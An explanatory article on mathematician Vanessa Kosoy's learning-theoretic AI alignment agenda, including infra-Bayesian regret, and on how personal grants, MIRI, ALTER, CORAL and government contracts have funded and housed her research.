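# Where to house AI alignment theory: Vanessa Kosoy, personal grants and ALTER

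## Vanessa Kosoy, the learning-theoretic agenda and the bodies that have supported it

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals that people intend. Much of the research consists of experiments on existing systems. A smaller part is mathematical theory, in which researchers try to define what an intelligent agent is and prove how it will behave. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician by training who spent years in the software industry, works on this theory. She calls her programme the learning-theoretic agenda and first described it in 2018. She has pursued it as an associate of a research institute, on personal grants, as a charity's employee and as a university student, and several of these arrangements overlapped. Her career therefore offers evidence about which kind of institution suits theoretical research on alignment.

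The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that spent most of its history on the mathematical foundations of alignment and has since turned to policy and public outreach. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) uses donors' money to make grants to individuals and small projects. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is an Israeli charity that David Manheim founded. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) is Kosoy's research team, now separate from ALTER.

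Kosoy came to the subject from outside academia. She told Will Petillo, who interviewed her in late 2023 or early 2024, that after a bachelor's degree in mathematics she worked in algorithm engineering, mostly on computer vision, and at one point ran a startup. Then she came across papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter on mathematical models of general intelligence, and began doing research in her free time and posting it on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers write. She was invited to workshops, and eventually MIRI offered to pay her for the research she was already doing. The LTFF money came later and allowed her to do research full time.

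### What the agenda tries to prove

Kosoy uses "agent" to mean a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world around it and uses them to make long-term plans. The term covers humans and hypothetical aliens as well as machines. The agenda aims to replace this informal description with a formal definition and work out what follows from it. In Kosoy (2023), *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she explains that a good enough theory would let researchers build models in which they can prove whether a particular AI design is aligned.

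She draws a comparison with cryptography, where security proofs often rest on unproven but well-supported conjectures. Such a proof shifts doubts about a system's safety to a list of stated assumptions, which people can check one at a time. It does not make the system safe by itself, since a user can still choose a birthday as a password.

The starting point is AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works, gives more weight to shorter programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It can't be computed, because some programs never halt and no algorithm can identify all of them. Kosoy's list of open problems begins with this limit and goes on to questions such as how an agent can value things it never observes directly, and how to recognise the goals of real, imperfect agents.

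An especially important item on the list is that AIXI does well on average over all the worlds it considers possible, but people live in only one of them. Kosoy wants a frequentist guarantee, meaning a proof that the learner approaches good behaviour in any world within a stated class. Two of her examples show why this is difficult. In the first, one action leads permanently to a good state and another permanently to a bad one, but in a second possible world the two are swapped. No learner can do well in both worlds, because the first choice is final. In the second example, the learner must guess a random password of 20 binary digits. The password takes only 20 bits to write down, but guessing it takes about half a million attempts on average, so learning time cannot depend only on how simple the world is to describe.

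The agenda also includes a proposed design for an aligned AI, Physicalist Superimitation. The AI would identify its user as a particular computation that the universe is running, infer the user's values from both that computation's reasoning and the user's behaviour, and act on those values. Kosoy describes the design as semi-formal. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure that it would do so in time, and she said that most of the work remained.

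### The case for theory, and the objection to it

Kosoy's main argument for theory is that trends fitted to the behavior of current systems may not continue. Behavior may change suddenly further along, and developers may switch to algorithms for which the old measurements mean little. She compares this to climate science without the physics, where scientists would have a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, but people could argue forever about whether one caused the other. Theory would also help researchers who never calculate anything with it, just as engine designers benefit from concepts such as heat, work and entropy.

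Her other argument is that trial and error doesn't work when a failure could kill everyone, because there is no second attempt. Companies can patch jailbreaks, the prompts that get a language model to ignore its restrictions, because everyone survives those failures.

Petillo raised the objection that researchers could study the systems people actually use, build theories from the data and revise them when new data prove them wrong. Petillo added that the leading companies have made impressive progress largely through experiment. Kosoy replied that the revision may come too late, because an empirical model predicts one step ahead and the cliff may be three steps ahead. She also said that algorithms are mathematical objects, so a theorist can study them without waiting for data, which a physicist often cannot do. She argues that theory has fallen behind and that extra effort should go there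 first, though she does not want to abandon experiments.

This is a good answer on the limits of trend lines, but it is less convincing on whether Kosoy's theory will reach the systems that companies build. Nearly all of those use deep learning, and Kosoy told Petillo that nobody has a good mathematical account of why deep learning works and that it is not the focus of her programme. She sees three ways her theory might still apply. Other researchers might produce a theory of deep learning that connects with hers; her theory might yield new kinds of algorithm; or engineers might design practical systems by analogy with simple ones that theorists understand, much as deep Q-learning, a method for training neural networks by reward, resembles an older method with proofs behind it. The first route depends on other people's success, and the second on competing with a very successful technology.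 The third gives up proofs about the system people would actually use, and those proofs were much of the theory's attraction.

Time is the other difficulty. By Kosoy's account, MIRI turned to policy because its people believed that too little time remained to develop the theory. She responded that policy only gains time, and that foundational theory is the most important use of it. She also said then that AI capable of posing an existential risk was probably multiple decades away. She thinks theory is the priority in practically any scenario, but a programme with most of its work still to do has a great deal to lose if such AI arrives sooner.

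LessWrong reviewers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* disagreed on a related point. One considered the approach overrated compared with agendas that rely on automating research. Another asked what the automated researchers would work on and suggested Kosoy's problems as a good candidate. If the second reviewer is right, automation would make precise problem statements more valuable, along with the people who can write and check them.

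### Infra-Bayesianism and regret

Infra-Bayesianism is the best-known part of the agenda, and Kosoy complains that readers often mistake it for the whole. She developed it with Alex Appel, according to AXRP (2021), a podcast on alignment research. In episode 14 of the podcast (2022), she described it as an answer to "non-realizability", which arises when a theorist cannot assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses.

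That situation is normal for any agent smaller than the world it lives in, and it becomes unavoidable when the world contains other agents. If Alice and Bob each simulate the other, neither simulation ever finishes. Kosoy addresses this by allowing partial hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns an exact probability to every observation, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent then chooses the action whose worst-case result across the set is best.

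A toy example makes this concrete. Suppose a learner faces two slot machines, or "arms", and pulls one of them in each round. Arm A always pays 0.6. Arm B pays a random amount whose mean nature chooses afresh each round, from anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, by a rule the learner does not know. Let K(x) be the set of reward distributions open to nature when the learner pulls arm x, and let r be the reward. The guaranteed value of the arm is then a minimum over that set:

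V(x) = min { E_P[r] : P ∈ K(x) }

Here E_P[r] is the average reward under the distribution P. For arm A the guaranteed value is 0.6 and for arm B it is 0.4, so the best guarantee available, V\*, is 0.6. Regret over N rounds is the gap between what the best guarantee would have brought in and what the learner can expect to earn:

Regret(N) = N × V\* − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N]

Over 1,000 rounds the benchmark is 600, so a learner that earns 570 has a regret of 30. It might earn 60 from pulling arm B 150 times, with nature choosing 0.4 every time, and 510 from pulling arm A the other 850 times.

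A learner that already knew both sets would have no reason to try arm B, but in a real learning problem it does not know them. Perhaps arm B's mean ranges from 0.7 to 0.9, in which case B guarantees 0.7 and a learner that stays with A forgoes 100 over the 1,000 rounds. The learner can find out only by trying B, and regret measures the reward lost in finding out. In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studies problems of this kind, where the sets are fixed but unknown and the learner knows only the class of hypotheses from which they come. She also restates the problem as a game in which the agent picks an arm and an adversary, which she elsewhere calls "Murphy", then picks a distribution from that arm's set. In her summary of a later paper, Kosoy specifies that the sets are convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in a set also belongs to it.

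If each set contains only one distribution, the minimum drops out and the formula becomes the standard definition of regret, for which strong results already exist. Kosoy's thesis quotes one for UCB, a method that always pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. With two arms and rewards between −1 and 1, its regret is at most 8√(2N ln N) + 6 over N rounds. That comes to about 946 for 1,000 rounds, which is too loose to be very useful, and about 42,000 for a million rounds, or 0.04 per round. The regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, which is the precise sense in which the algorithm learns. Kosoy proves bounds of the same general type for certain families of sets.

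The guarantee is cautious. If nature chooses 0.9 in every round of the toy example, a learner that always pulls arm A earns 600 and has zero regret, although arm B would have earned it 900. The theory's usefulness will depend on how narrow an agent can make its sets, because a hypothesis that allows almost any outcome guarantees very little.

### What the work needs from a home

Kosoy has been most explicit about the need for people, telling Petillo that the main bottleneck was the number of theorists. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, has argued that adding researchers to an existing alignment programme helps little. Kosoy disagrees about her own programme, which she thinks has many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. But few candidates qualify. MATS's *Agent Foundations*, the page for a track she led in a training programme for AI safety researchers, calls for experience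 in proving difficult original theorems and a background in the theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis. An organisation that houses this work has to find and train such people, which is a larger task than paying one researcher's salary.

One can readily infer the need for patience from the agenda's progress and output. Five years after first setting it out, Kosoy still described most of the work as undone, and it has so far produced only definitions, theorems and conjectures. Nobody can sell these, and a funder who wants a working system within a grant period will be disappointed.

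Few people can judge the results, though this too is an inference. The master's thesis has around 50 pages of main text and more than 100 pages of appendices, mostly proofs, and the people qualified to check them come from much the same small pool as those qualified to write them. Early on, there was often no formal publication to judge. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) praised her "optimal estimators", a framework for reasoning about mathematical facts not yet proved, as a large body of work, and noted that it had appeared mainly on an online forum. A funder must therefore recruit a specialist referee or rely on reputation.

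Equipment probably matters little, since proofs need no large computing cluster and Kosoy says a lack of data does not hold the research back. This could change if she carries out her long-term plan for an experimental group working closely with her.

Kosoy warns that a breakthrough in the theory of deep learning could make AI more powerful as well as better understood, and that researchers in that area need the discipline to withhold results if necessary. So a suitable home should also tolerate some unpublished work, which may be hard for an institution that judges people by their papers.

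### Roles since 2015

Kosoy's paid position at MIRI began between September and December 2015, though she may have been an unpaid associate earlier. Before 2015, MIRI's research associates were mostly unpaid collaborators. MIRI made the role a paid one after its summer fundraiser, which ended on 31 August according to *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015). MIRI's review of 2015 names Kosoy among seven people who made significant contributions as research associates, a role for researchers based elsewhere who spent much of their time on MIRI projects.

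The end of the arrangement is harder to date. MATS described her as a MIRI associate in May 2024. MIRI's *Our Team* still listed her that December, but gave an old software job as her affiliation, so the entry may have been outdated. By then MIRI had shifted its focus to policy. In the discussion of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, one supporter of the shift wondered whether staff recruited for technical knowledge could adapt to it. Kosoy told Petillo that she had taken no part in the change.

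Kosoy was on ALTER's board by April 2022, when she advertised for a mathematician to work on the agenda, but she joined its research staff only in 2024. Her LessWrong profile now lists roles at CORAL, ALTER and the Technion, a university in Haifa, and states that her doctoral research and her CORAL and ALTER research "are one and the same". Comparing these institutions by their output could therefore mean counting the same theorem two or three times.

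| Dates | Role | Overlapped with |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 to at least May 2024 | Paid research associate, MIRI | ALTER board, LTFF grants, master's degree |
| By April 2022 to at least May 2024 | Board member, ALTER | MIRI, LTFF grants, master's degree |
| By early 2024 | Full-time researcher with LTFF grants | MIRI, ALTER board |
| Until May 2024 | Master's student, Hebrew University of Jerusalem | MIRI, ALTER board |
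| From 2024 | Research staff, ALTER; later director of AI research | CORAL, Technion |
| Held in or after June 2025 | Research lead, CORAL | ALTER, Technion |
| Held in or after June 2025 | PhD student, Technion | ALTER, CORAL |

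## Grants and stipends paid directly to the researcher

The simplest way to support a theorist is to pay her directly rather than through an employer. She applies to a fund, and a manager assesses the application. Kosoy received two LTFF grants of $100,000 this way. MIRI also paid her directly, without employing her.

### How LTFF decided

Kosoy applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2020. According to the fund's report on that grant round, *November 2020* (2020), LTFF received three times as many applications as in the previous round and twice as many good ones, judged by the managers' average scores. It supported ten projects with up to $355,000 in total, and made one more grant outside the round. Kosoy's $100,000 grant was the largest of the ten, nearly twice the size of the next.

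Oliver Habryka, the manager who wrote up the grant, wrote that he had not had the chance to understand the agenda fully and had relied mainly on references. Researchers at MIRI and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, along with a few independent researchers, were strongly positive. Not all of them considered Kosoy's direction the most promising in the field, but almost all thought it was worth pursuing and that she should be funded to do so.

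Habryka also had some evidence of his own. He had benefited from Kosoy's work on quantilization, a way of limiting how hard an AI system optimises, and on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's goals from their behaviour. He also admired her reviews and criticisms of other people's research. He ended up more excited about this grant than about any other in the round.

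This is decent evidence that Kosoy is a capable researcher. It is weaker evidence about the agenda, because "worth pursuing" is a low bar and Habryka does not mention anyone checking a proof for the fund. MIRI was already paying her, so its referees probably knew the work well but were not disinterested. Habryka was also enthusiastic partly because such researchers were scarce; he wrote that he had great difficulty finding technical safety researchers he was excited about. That is a sensible reason to back a promising person, but it is not evidence that the theorems are correct or will ever matter.

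Habryka later described a grant to Alexander Turner, another alignment researcher. He disagreed with Turner's choice of research directions, but he followed the work closely enough to find more insight in it than he had expected. In Kosoy's case, he had no such familiarity with the work against which to check what the referees told him.

LTFF could have checked Kosoy's work better by paying a mathematician to work through one of its central proofs. The fund had sought an outside review in the same 2020 round, when another manager, Adam Gleave, recommended a grant to a PhD student who wished to remain anonymous. Because donors could not scrutinise that grant, the fund asked Rohin Shah, a safety researcher with no ties to it, to review the case. Checking a proof would have gone a long way towards showing whether Kosoy's work was correct, at modest cost, though its relevance would still have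 been a matter of judgement.

### The second grant and the level of pay

When a grant runs out, the researcher has to apply again. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe Kosoy's second grant in *April 2023*, a report on LTFF's decisions from January 2022 to April 2023. The fund was larger and busier by then. Over that period it paid out 327 grants, accepted 37% of applications and took a median of 29 days to respond.

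Habryka also handled the second application. He had still engaged relatively little with the agenda, again had positive references, and had found nobody who could explain the work to him in a fairly straightforward way. He guessed that the work would mostly help by exposing confusions and mistaken assumptions about machine intelligence, but he was deferring to other people so much that he did not particularly trust this prediction. The second decision adds little to the first as evidence about the agenda, since the fund had found no new way to assess it.

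The $100,000 covered half of Kosoy's stipend for two years, or $50,000 a year. MIRI paid the other half, so her full stipend was about $100,000 a year.

Habryka usually started from industry pay minus 30%, as other LTFF managers often did. By that rule, a stipend of $100,000 matches an industry salary of about $143,000, and $50,000 alone matches about $71,000. The comparison is rough because managers tried to estimate what a grantee would earn where they worked, and Habryka gave no such estimate for Kosoy, who lives in Israel. The rule also allowed much larger grants, such as Turner's 2023 grant of $220,000 for one year.

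A stipend is worth less than a salary of the same size. Habryka thought self-employed people should generally get 20% to 40% more than employees, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. On that basis, a $100,000 stipend is equivalent to a salary of roughly $71,000 to $83,000. Personal grants therefore have low overhead partly because the researcher takes on costs that an employer would otherwise cover.

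The 30% discount was meant partly to deter people who wanted grants because they expected to be lightly supervised and to get away with little visible progress. In a field as slow as Kosoy's, a manager who cannot follow the mathematics will struggle to tell such people from honest researchers.

The fund itself can also run short of money. LTFF raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less money was available, and Bergal estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In July 2023 Bergal and colleagues reported reserves of just under $1 million, about one month's spending. The fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared its bar. It was also trying to become less dependent on Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had supplied about 45% of its funding in 2022. Kosoy's grant went through, but a researcher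 whose programme may need a decade or more can't plan very far ahead on this kind of support.

### MIRI's stipend and the change of 2024

Kosoy wrote in a disclosure on LessWrong that, as a MIRI research associate, she received funding but was not an employee and was not privy to the organisation's internal operation or secrets. MIRI also listed its associates separately from its full-time research staff. Neither description mentions set deliverables, and in practice MIRI seems to have required little of her beyond continuing the research.

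This distance had benefits, since Kosoy could post her results for anyone to read. Abram Demski, who worked on MIRI's Agent Foundations team, later wrote that highly secretive work there had left him with a "somewhat burned-out feeling" and that a lack of feedback slows such research significantly.

The stipend also lasted through several changes of direction at MIRI. In 2013 MIRI made its main focus agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. According to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, it moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research in 2017, and by the end of 2020 its leaders judged that this had largely failed. Theory continued on a smaller scale. The 2024 update put policy and communications ahead of all research. One person at MIRI disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage in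 the medium to long term.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave a second reason besides the shortage of time Kosoy had described: the organisation had become relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with the Agent Foundations team. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected its kind of work to produce significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered keeping the team as an independent group, with MIRI handling its money as fiscal sponsor, but decided against it.

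MIRI made this decision because its leaders had changed their minds about how much time was left, not because they thought the research was bad. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" in the same announcement, and in the comments on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), one employee called the team a "slam dunk at the time". A theorist can do little to guard against such a change, since even excellent results would not have altered the forecast.

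The effect on Kosoy is less clear. The June announcement concerned the staff team and did not mention her. A member of MIRI's communications staff told Roko (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum that some alignment research continued, though "much less than before". MIRI's money did not disappear from her funding at once. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her unsuccessful application on the crowdfunding site Manifund, lists MIRI among her sources of money over the previous 12 months. It also lists ARIA, whose funding stream was still new in mid-2024, so the application probably dates from after MIRI's change of course. It is uncertain when the stipend ended, but she could hardly count on renewal from leaders who had lost hope in similar work.

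The application also shows that Kosoy received personal grants while she was already leading a group, CORAL. Alex Appel was its other member, and she was trying to hire a third researcher, but the money from MIRI and LTFF still went to her personally and not to the group. LTER, a project set up to support research on her agenda, also kept her funding separate. It employed Appel and Gergely Szucs, while Kosoy advised and managed the research. This let funders support Kosoy without funding her team, but it also meant that the team's direction depended on a stipend outside its own budget.

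### What came out, and who could check it

Kosoy published most of her work from these years as posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for specialists. The main posts were on infra-Bayesianism, written with Appel. They began to appear in 2020, shortly before the first LTFF grant, so that grant did not fund the original idea. In 2021 she followed them with posts on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends the theory to agents that are part of the physical universe they reason about. The 2023 status report on the agenda was also published as a post.

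Forum posts are quick to publish, free to read and open to comment. Kosoy both received comments and wrote them, with hundreds posted on the Alignment Forum by 2020. But forum readers have no duty to work through a long proof, and a post can get a lot of approval from people who skipped the mathematics. LessWrong runs an annual review to pick out posts that have held up over time, which is a useful measure of influence but a poor substitute for refereeing.

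The few people able to check the results were largely the same people a grantmaker would ask for a reference. Favourable comments on the posts and favourable references to LTFF were therefore not really independent, and a mistake or blind spot common to this small group could go undetected in both.

### Abram Demski after MIRI

Demski's experience shows the risk to a theorist of having one employer instead of several funders. A little over a month after losing his job, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone to MIRI's decision process, and then to applying for grants and jobs. He had opened a Patreon account, where supporters pay a regular sum, because he preferred being paid by many people who valued his work to regularly justifying it in grant applications. One commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds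 of supporters at his highest level to make up a salary.

By his own account, grants and donations covered his research for both 2025 and 2026, and in early 2026 he was seeking funds for 2027. In 2025 he supervised four people through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and two of them became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*, a paper he had drafted the year before. He also wrote a follow-up paper and published a post every day in November. He made less progress on the public videos of his research meetings, with only two online when he reported on the year. He disliked listening to himself and found the editing hard, and an employer could have given that job to someone else.

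Researchers with personal funding don't have to work alone, since they can find collaborators through programmes that other people run, as Kosoy did at MATS. LTFF also gave one independent researcher a grant to pay someone to work alongside them, and the researcher advertised the position in *Work with me on agent foundations*. But training programmes usually last months, and Kosoy's agenda needs people who stay for years.

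Kosoy was better protected than Demski in one respect: two funders each paid half her stipend, so she would lose only half if one withdrew. But LTFF had relied on MIRI's researchers for its first decision, so a loss of confidence at MIRI could have cost her both halves. Both funders also had difficulties within a year of each other, LTFF with its reserves in mid-2023 and MIRI with its change of priorities in 2024.

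Direct funding has still served Kosoy fairly well. It gave her years to develop an unusual programme, and there is no sign that either funder told her what to prove. But she already had five years of paid association with MIRI and a long public record when LTFF first considered her. Habryka would have found it much harder to fund a newcomer with equally good mathematics but nobody to vouch for it.

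## ALTER as host: hiring, contracts and the separate CORAL team

A personal grant supports one researcher, but Kosoy's agenda needs several. To employ more people, someone has to run payroll, hold the money in a bank account, find candidates and sign contracts with funders that do not pay individuals. ALTER began doing this for Kosoy's research in 2022, soon after it was founded.

### A charity with many projects

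David Manheim began setting up ALTER in 2021. In 2022 ALTER announced that it had incorporated as an *amutah*, an Israeli non-profit. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism projects, had paid the first start-up costs, and an LTFF grant had covered Manheim's salary and other costs for six months. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, then gave ALTER most of its operating money for the next 18 months and made a separate grant to hire a researcher for Kosoy's agenda. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had also tentatively offered a substantial grant, and ALTER expected this funding to last through 2024.

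The administration was difficult, and a researcher gains a good deal by leaving it to someone else. Manheim wrote of a "byzantine mess of regulations" that the charity had to get through before it could function. In mid-2023 ALTER reported that problems with Israeli banks had made it difficult to receive grants, though it had largely solved them by then.

Mathematics was only one of ALTER's projects, and its main work is now AI policy. Manheim helps write international standards, including one on human oversight of AI systems. ALTER has also encouraged Israel to take part in the Biological Weapons Convention, which Israel has not joined, and has studied how hospitals could use genetic sequencing to detect new pathogens. It also has a side project to get Israel to iodize its table salt, because it estimates that iodine deficiency lowers the IQ of the median child born there by about 4 points.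 ALTER reported that by mid-2026 the oversight standard was close to final and the government was reviewing the salt regulation.

A charity this broad could employ mathematicians but not really supervise them. ALTER said in 2023 that it needed a research manager but had no money for one. Manheim screened research proposals himself, but ALTER acknowledged that he had limited ability to tell whether a machine-learning project would help safety more than AI capabilities, and it relied on informal advice from researchers elsewhere. Judging new work on the learning-theoretic agenda fell mainly to Kosoy, who also sat on ALTER's board, and this was a lot to ask on top of her own mathematical research.

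### The first hire and the prize

In April 2022, Kosoy advertised for a mathematician, offering between $60,000 and $180,000 from the FTX grant. Her own stipend was about $100,000. The hire was expected to produce results with little or no guidance, which in practice meant learning an unfamiliar theory, largely from long forum posts, and extending it alone.

ALTER admitted in mid-2023 that the hire was "not as successful as hoped", but did not explain what had gone wrong. Kosoy planned to give future recruits more guidance, spend more time with them, and hire people only once their concrete research plans were clear. This suggests that too little guidance and unclear plans were part of the problem.

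By then a second recruiting effort was under way. In September 2022 ALTER had announced a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before 1 October 2023. Kosoy would choose three finalists, and each judge on a panel would score them from 0 to 4. A winner needed at least 12 of a possible 16 points, an average of 3 per judge. Kosoy wrote that her main reason for organising the prize was to hire people who would continue the work.

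The prize had one advantage over the advertisement as a way of hiring: ALTER would see a finished piece of mathematics before committing to a salary. But contestants had to risk months of unpaid work, and ALTER promised them no mentorship. Kosoy was usually willing to comment on a well-written proposal, and she and Alex Appel often answered technical questions online. Still, she saw it as an advantage that the prize would identify people who could work with minimal guidance. ALTER was therefore seeking the same rare independence as it had with the advertisement, and had not yet learned how badly hiring on that basis could go.

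The prize seems not to have been awarded. Under its rules, any winner would be announced publicly, but ALTER did not mention the prize in its first regular update after the deadline or in the next five. Most likely, no entry scored 12. ALTER later set up a different prize, an annual award for AI safety research done in Israel, and had chosen a winner by mid-2026.

### FTX's collapse and the money that replaced it

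FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, when ALTER had spent or committed about a third of its initial grant. ALTER eventually reached a settlement with the FTX debtors, who were recovering money for the exchange's creditors, and returned everything it had not spent. A host is valuable in such a case because a mathematician holding the same money as a personal grant would have had to negotiate with the bankrupt company's lawyers alone.

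The first replacement funding came from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random draw decides who directs the whole pot. By mid-2023 ALTER had been promised enough to fund one researcher. The money went to a new US project, which had Ashgro as its fiscal sponsor and hired Gergely Szucs. The project gave funders a way to pay for learning theory outside Israel. ALTER called it independent but continued to help it, and later referred to it as ALTER-US. It appears to be the same project as LTER.

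Around the end of 2023, ALTER was awarded a larger sum, $339,900. Lightspeed Grants supplied $316,900 of this and restricted it to learning theory and mathematical alignment. SFF had intended its own award to go first to ALTER's general expenses and then to learning theory, but it treated the award as a top-up to Lightspeed's and so added only $23,000. This left Kosoy's agenda with plenty of money but ALTER without enough for its own core work in 2024. A charity that hosts a popular project can thus end up worse off if other funders count the project's restricted money as the charity's own.

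The war that began in October 2023 nearly stopped ALTER's biosecurity and salt work, because the government had little attention to spare. The war affected the mathematical work less, and the American project continued. By mid-2024 it had also hired Appel, as MIRI moved away from mathematical research. ALTER described the research directions as promising, though there had been "no additional concrete outputs" in the previous half year apart from Szucs's post applying infra-Bayesian ideas to quantum physics and some work by MATS scholars.

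### The ARIA contract, link by link

In 2024 Kosoy's team found a government funder, ARIA, whose £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to show that AI agents can model and verify critical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the theory strand that funded Kosoy was meant to produce formal languages for describing the world, stating safety requirements and writing proofs that a computer can check. ARIA wanted these languages to represent several kinds of uncertainty, and it recruited experts in imprecise probability, among other fields. Infra-Bayesianism, which uses sets of probability distributions, fits that aim well. Other parts of Kosoy's agenda, such as inferring a user's values, are much further from what ARIA asked for.

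At the end of 2024, ALTER explained how the arrangement worked:

1. ARIA paid for the research and held quarterly review meetings. Kosoy and Manheim planned to attend the one in February 2025.
2. Ashgro signed the contract with ARIA. As fiscal sponsor, it gave the American project the legal standing to do so.
3. ALTER became Ashgro's subcontractor. It employed Kosoy and supplied a small amount of Manheim's time for management.
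4. Kosoy was principal investigator, so she did research of her own and also managed the team in the United States.

The money therefore reached Kosoy last, although she was in charge of the science. ARIA lists only Kosoy and ALTER for the project, leaving out the fiscal sponsor.

ALTER has not published the value of the contract or the shares that it and Ashgro kept. As an invented example, if each kept 10% of what it received, Ashgro would pass on $90 of every $100 that ARIA paid towards Kosoy's employment, and ALTER would have $81 left for her salary, insurance and payroll taxes. Money for the American team would go through Ashgro alone, leaving $90. A grant paid straight to Kosoy would have avoided both deductions, but it would not have given her a team or an employer.

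ALTER had its own reason to want the work, because contract income is unrestricted, while many grants come with conditions. It had sought such income partly to pay a political lobbyist on salt iodization, which is hard to do with grant money. In mid-2025 ALTER said that income from ARIA, a UK agency, and from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, gave it the freedom to do so. ARIA's payments for mathematics therefore helped make room in ALTER's budget for a campaign on salt iodization in Israel. This was acceptable, since overhead exists to cover a host's general costs, but it gave ALTER a financial interest in keeping the contract.

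It was also a fragile way to pay for a charity. At the end of 2024 ALTER had very little in reserve, and RAND and ARIA accounted for almost all its expected income for 2025. ALTER did not know whether either would continue beyond October. SFF had given it nothing in its main funding round, which had too many applicants. One SFF grantor said that Israel was not a priority country, and another said that organisations with several priorities were harder to evaluate. The second comment was reasonable, though ALTER called it "unfortunate", because someone who can assess a regret bound may be unable to judge work on metagenomic sequencing, and a single grant to ALTER's general budget would have supported both.

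### CORAL as a separate team

ALTER said in mid-2024 that it was splitting off the mathematics more fully, and by July 2025 it described Kosoy's team, CORAL, as a separate organisation with "new and additional support". The split began before SFF's grantors gave their feedback, but it does deal with their complaint, because a funder can now assess CORAL without forming a view on ALTER's work on salt or biosecurity.

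CORAL is still not fully separate from ALTER, which pays Kosoy's salary and does some of CORAL's administration. The team therefore depends on ALTER's survival. ALTER's prospects have improved since 2024. Open Philanthropy and two SFF grantors gave it money for AI policy in 2025. By mid-2026 its contract with RAND had ended, but it expected to be funded until the end of 2028, subject to completing some new grants.

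Kosoy reports in her Manifund application that CORAL spent about $400,000 in a year, with funding from ARIA, the donor lottery, LTFF, MIRI and SFF. If that included a full year of Kosoy's stipend, about $300,000 was left for everything else. This is a modest budget for a team of two or three people, but five funders are a lot to satisfy.

Money also helped recruitment less than one might expect. By the start of 2024, well over 100 people had joined a list of those interested in mathematical alignment. Szucs, hired at about the same time, had left by July 2025 to pursue interests unrelated to mathematics or alignment. That left Kosoy and Appel, who had worked together since before ALTER existed. After three years of advertising, prizes and grants, nobody new to the agenda had joined the team and stayed. The team's two departures fit Kosoy's view that theorists are the scarcest resource, a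 shortage no host can overcome simply by offering a salary. However, two departures are weak evidence, and Szucs's reasons seem to have been personal.

The Manifund application to fund a third researcher is undated, but it lists only Kosoy and Appel as the team, so it was written after Szucs left. It doesn't list Open Philanthropy or AISI among recent funders, so it probably dates from around the middle of 2025, before their money had started to arrive.

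From the application, Kosoy seems to have learned from the first hire. In 2022 she had wanted someone who needed almost no help, but she now planned to find a researcher, train them and then write papers with them, all in about a year. She listed not finding anyone suitable and hiring someone who turned out to lack the skill among the likely causes of failure. The budget covered salary, employment costs, overhead and conference travel.

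The crowdfunding appeal raised nothing and attracted no comments. This is poor evidence about the research, because few visitors to a crowdfunding site could assess compositional learning theory, one of the topics on offer. It does suggest that CORAL can't rely on small donors to pay for growth. A year is also a short time to train someone for this work and for them to produce papers, and a cautious candidate might reasonably have wanted a longer commitment.

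### Which grants are still running

In mid-2026 ALTER reported that CORAL had funding until about the end of 2027 from "AISI / ARIA" and Open Philanthropy. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Klemin, 2025). ALTER used the new name for the funder's support of ALTER itself but the old one for its support of CORAL, possibly because CORAL's grant was made before the change.

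ARIA lists Kosoy's original project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", as closed, although 15 of the 22 projects in the same strand are still active. ARIA gives no reason for the closure, and the contract may simply have ended. Either way, that contract can't be paying CORAL until 2027.

The Alignment Project, a newer fund, is a better explanation. AISI runs it with a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists, and ARIA is one of its backers, so a single grant from it could easily be described as money from "AISI / ARIA". The fund's research agenda also fits Kosoy's work. One part of it, AISI's *Learning Theory*, asks for guarantees about agents that could run on real hardware. It also asks for a way of favouring simple hypotheses that a computer can handle in a reasonable time, and suggests two of Kosoy's constructions as possible starting points. This takes up the first problem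 on her own list, that AIXI cannot be computed.

It is unconfirmed whether CORAL is among the fund's first 60 grantees. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the winning projects, and CORAL's is not one of them. CORAL's money could have come from AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which gives non-profits and universities between £50,000 and £200,000. An Alignment Project grant is still more likely, because it would account for both names.

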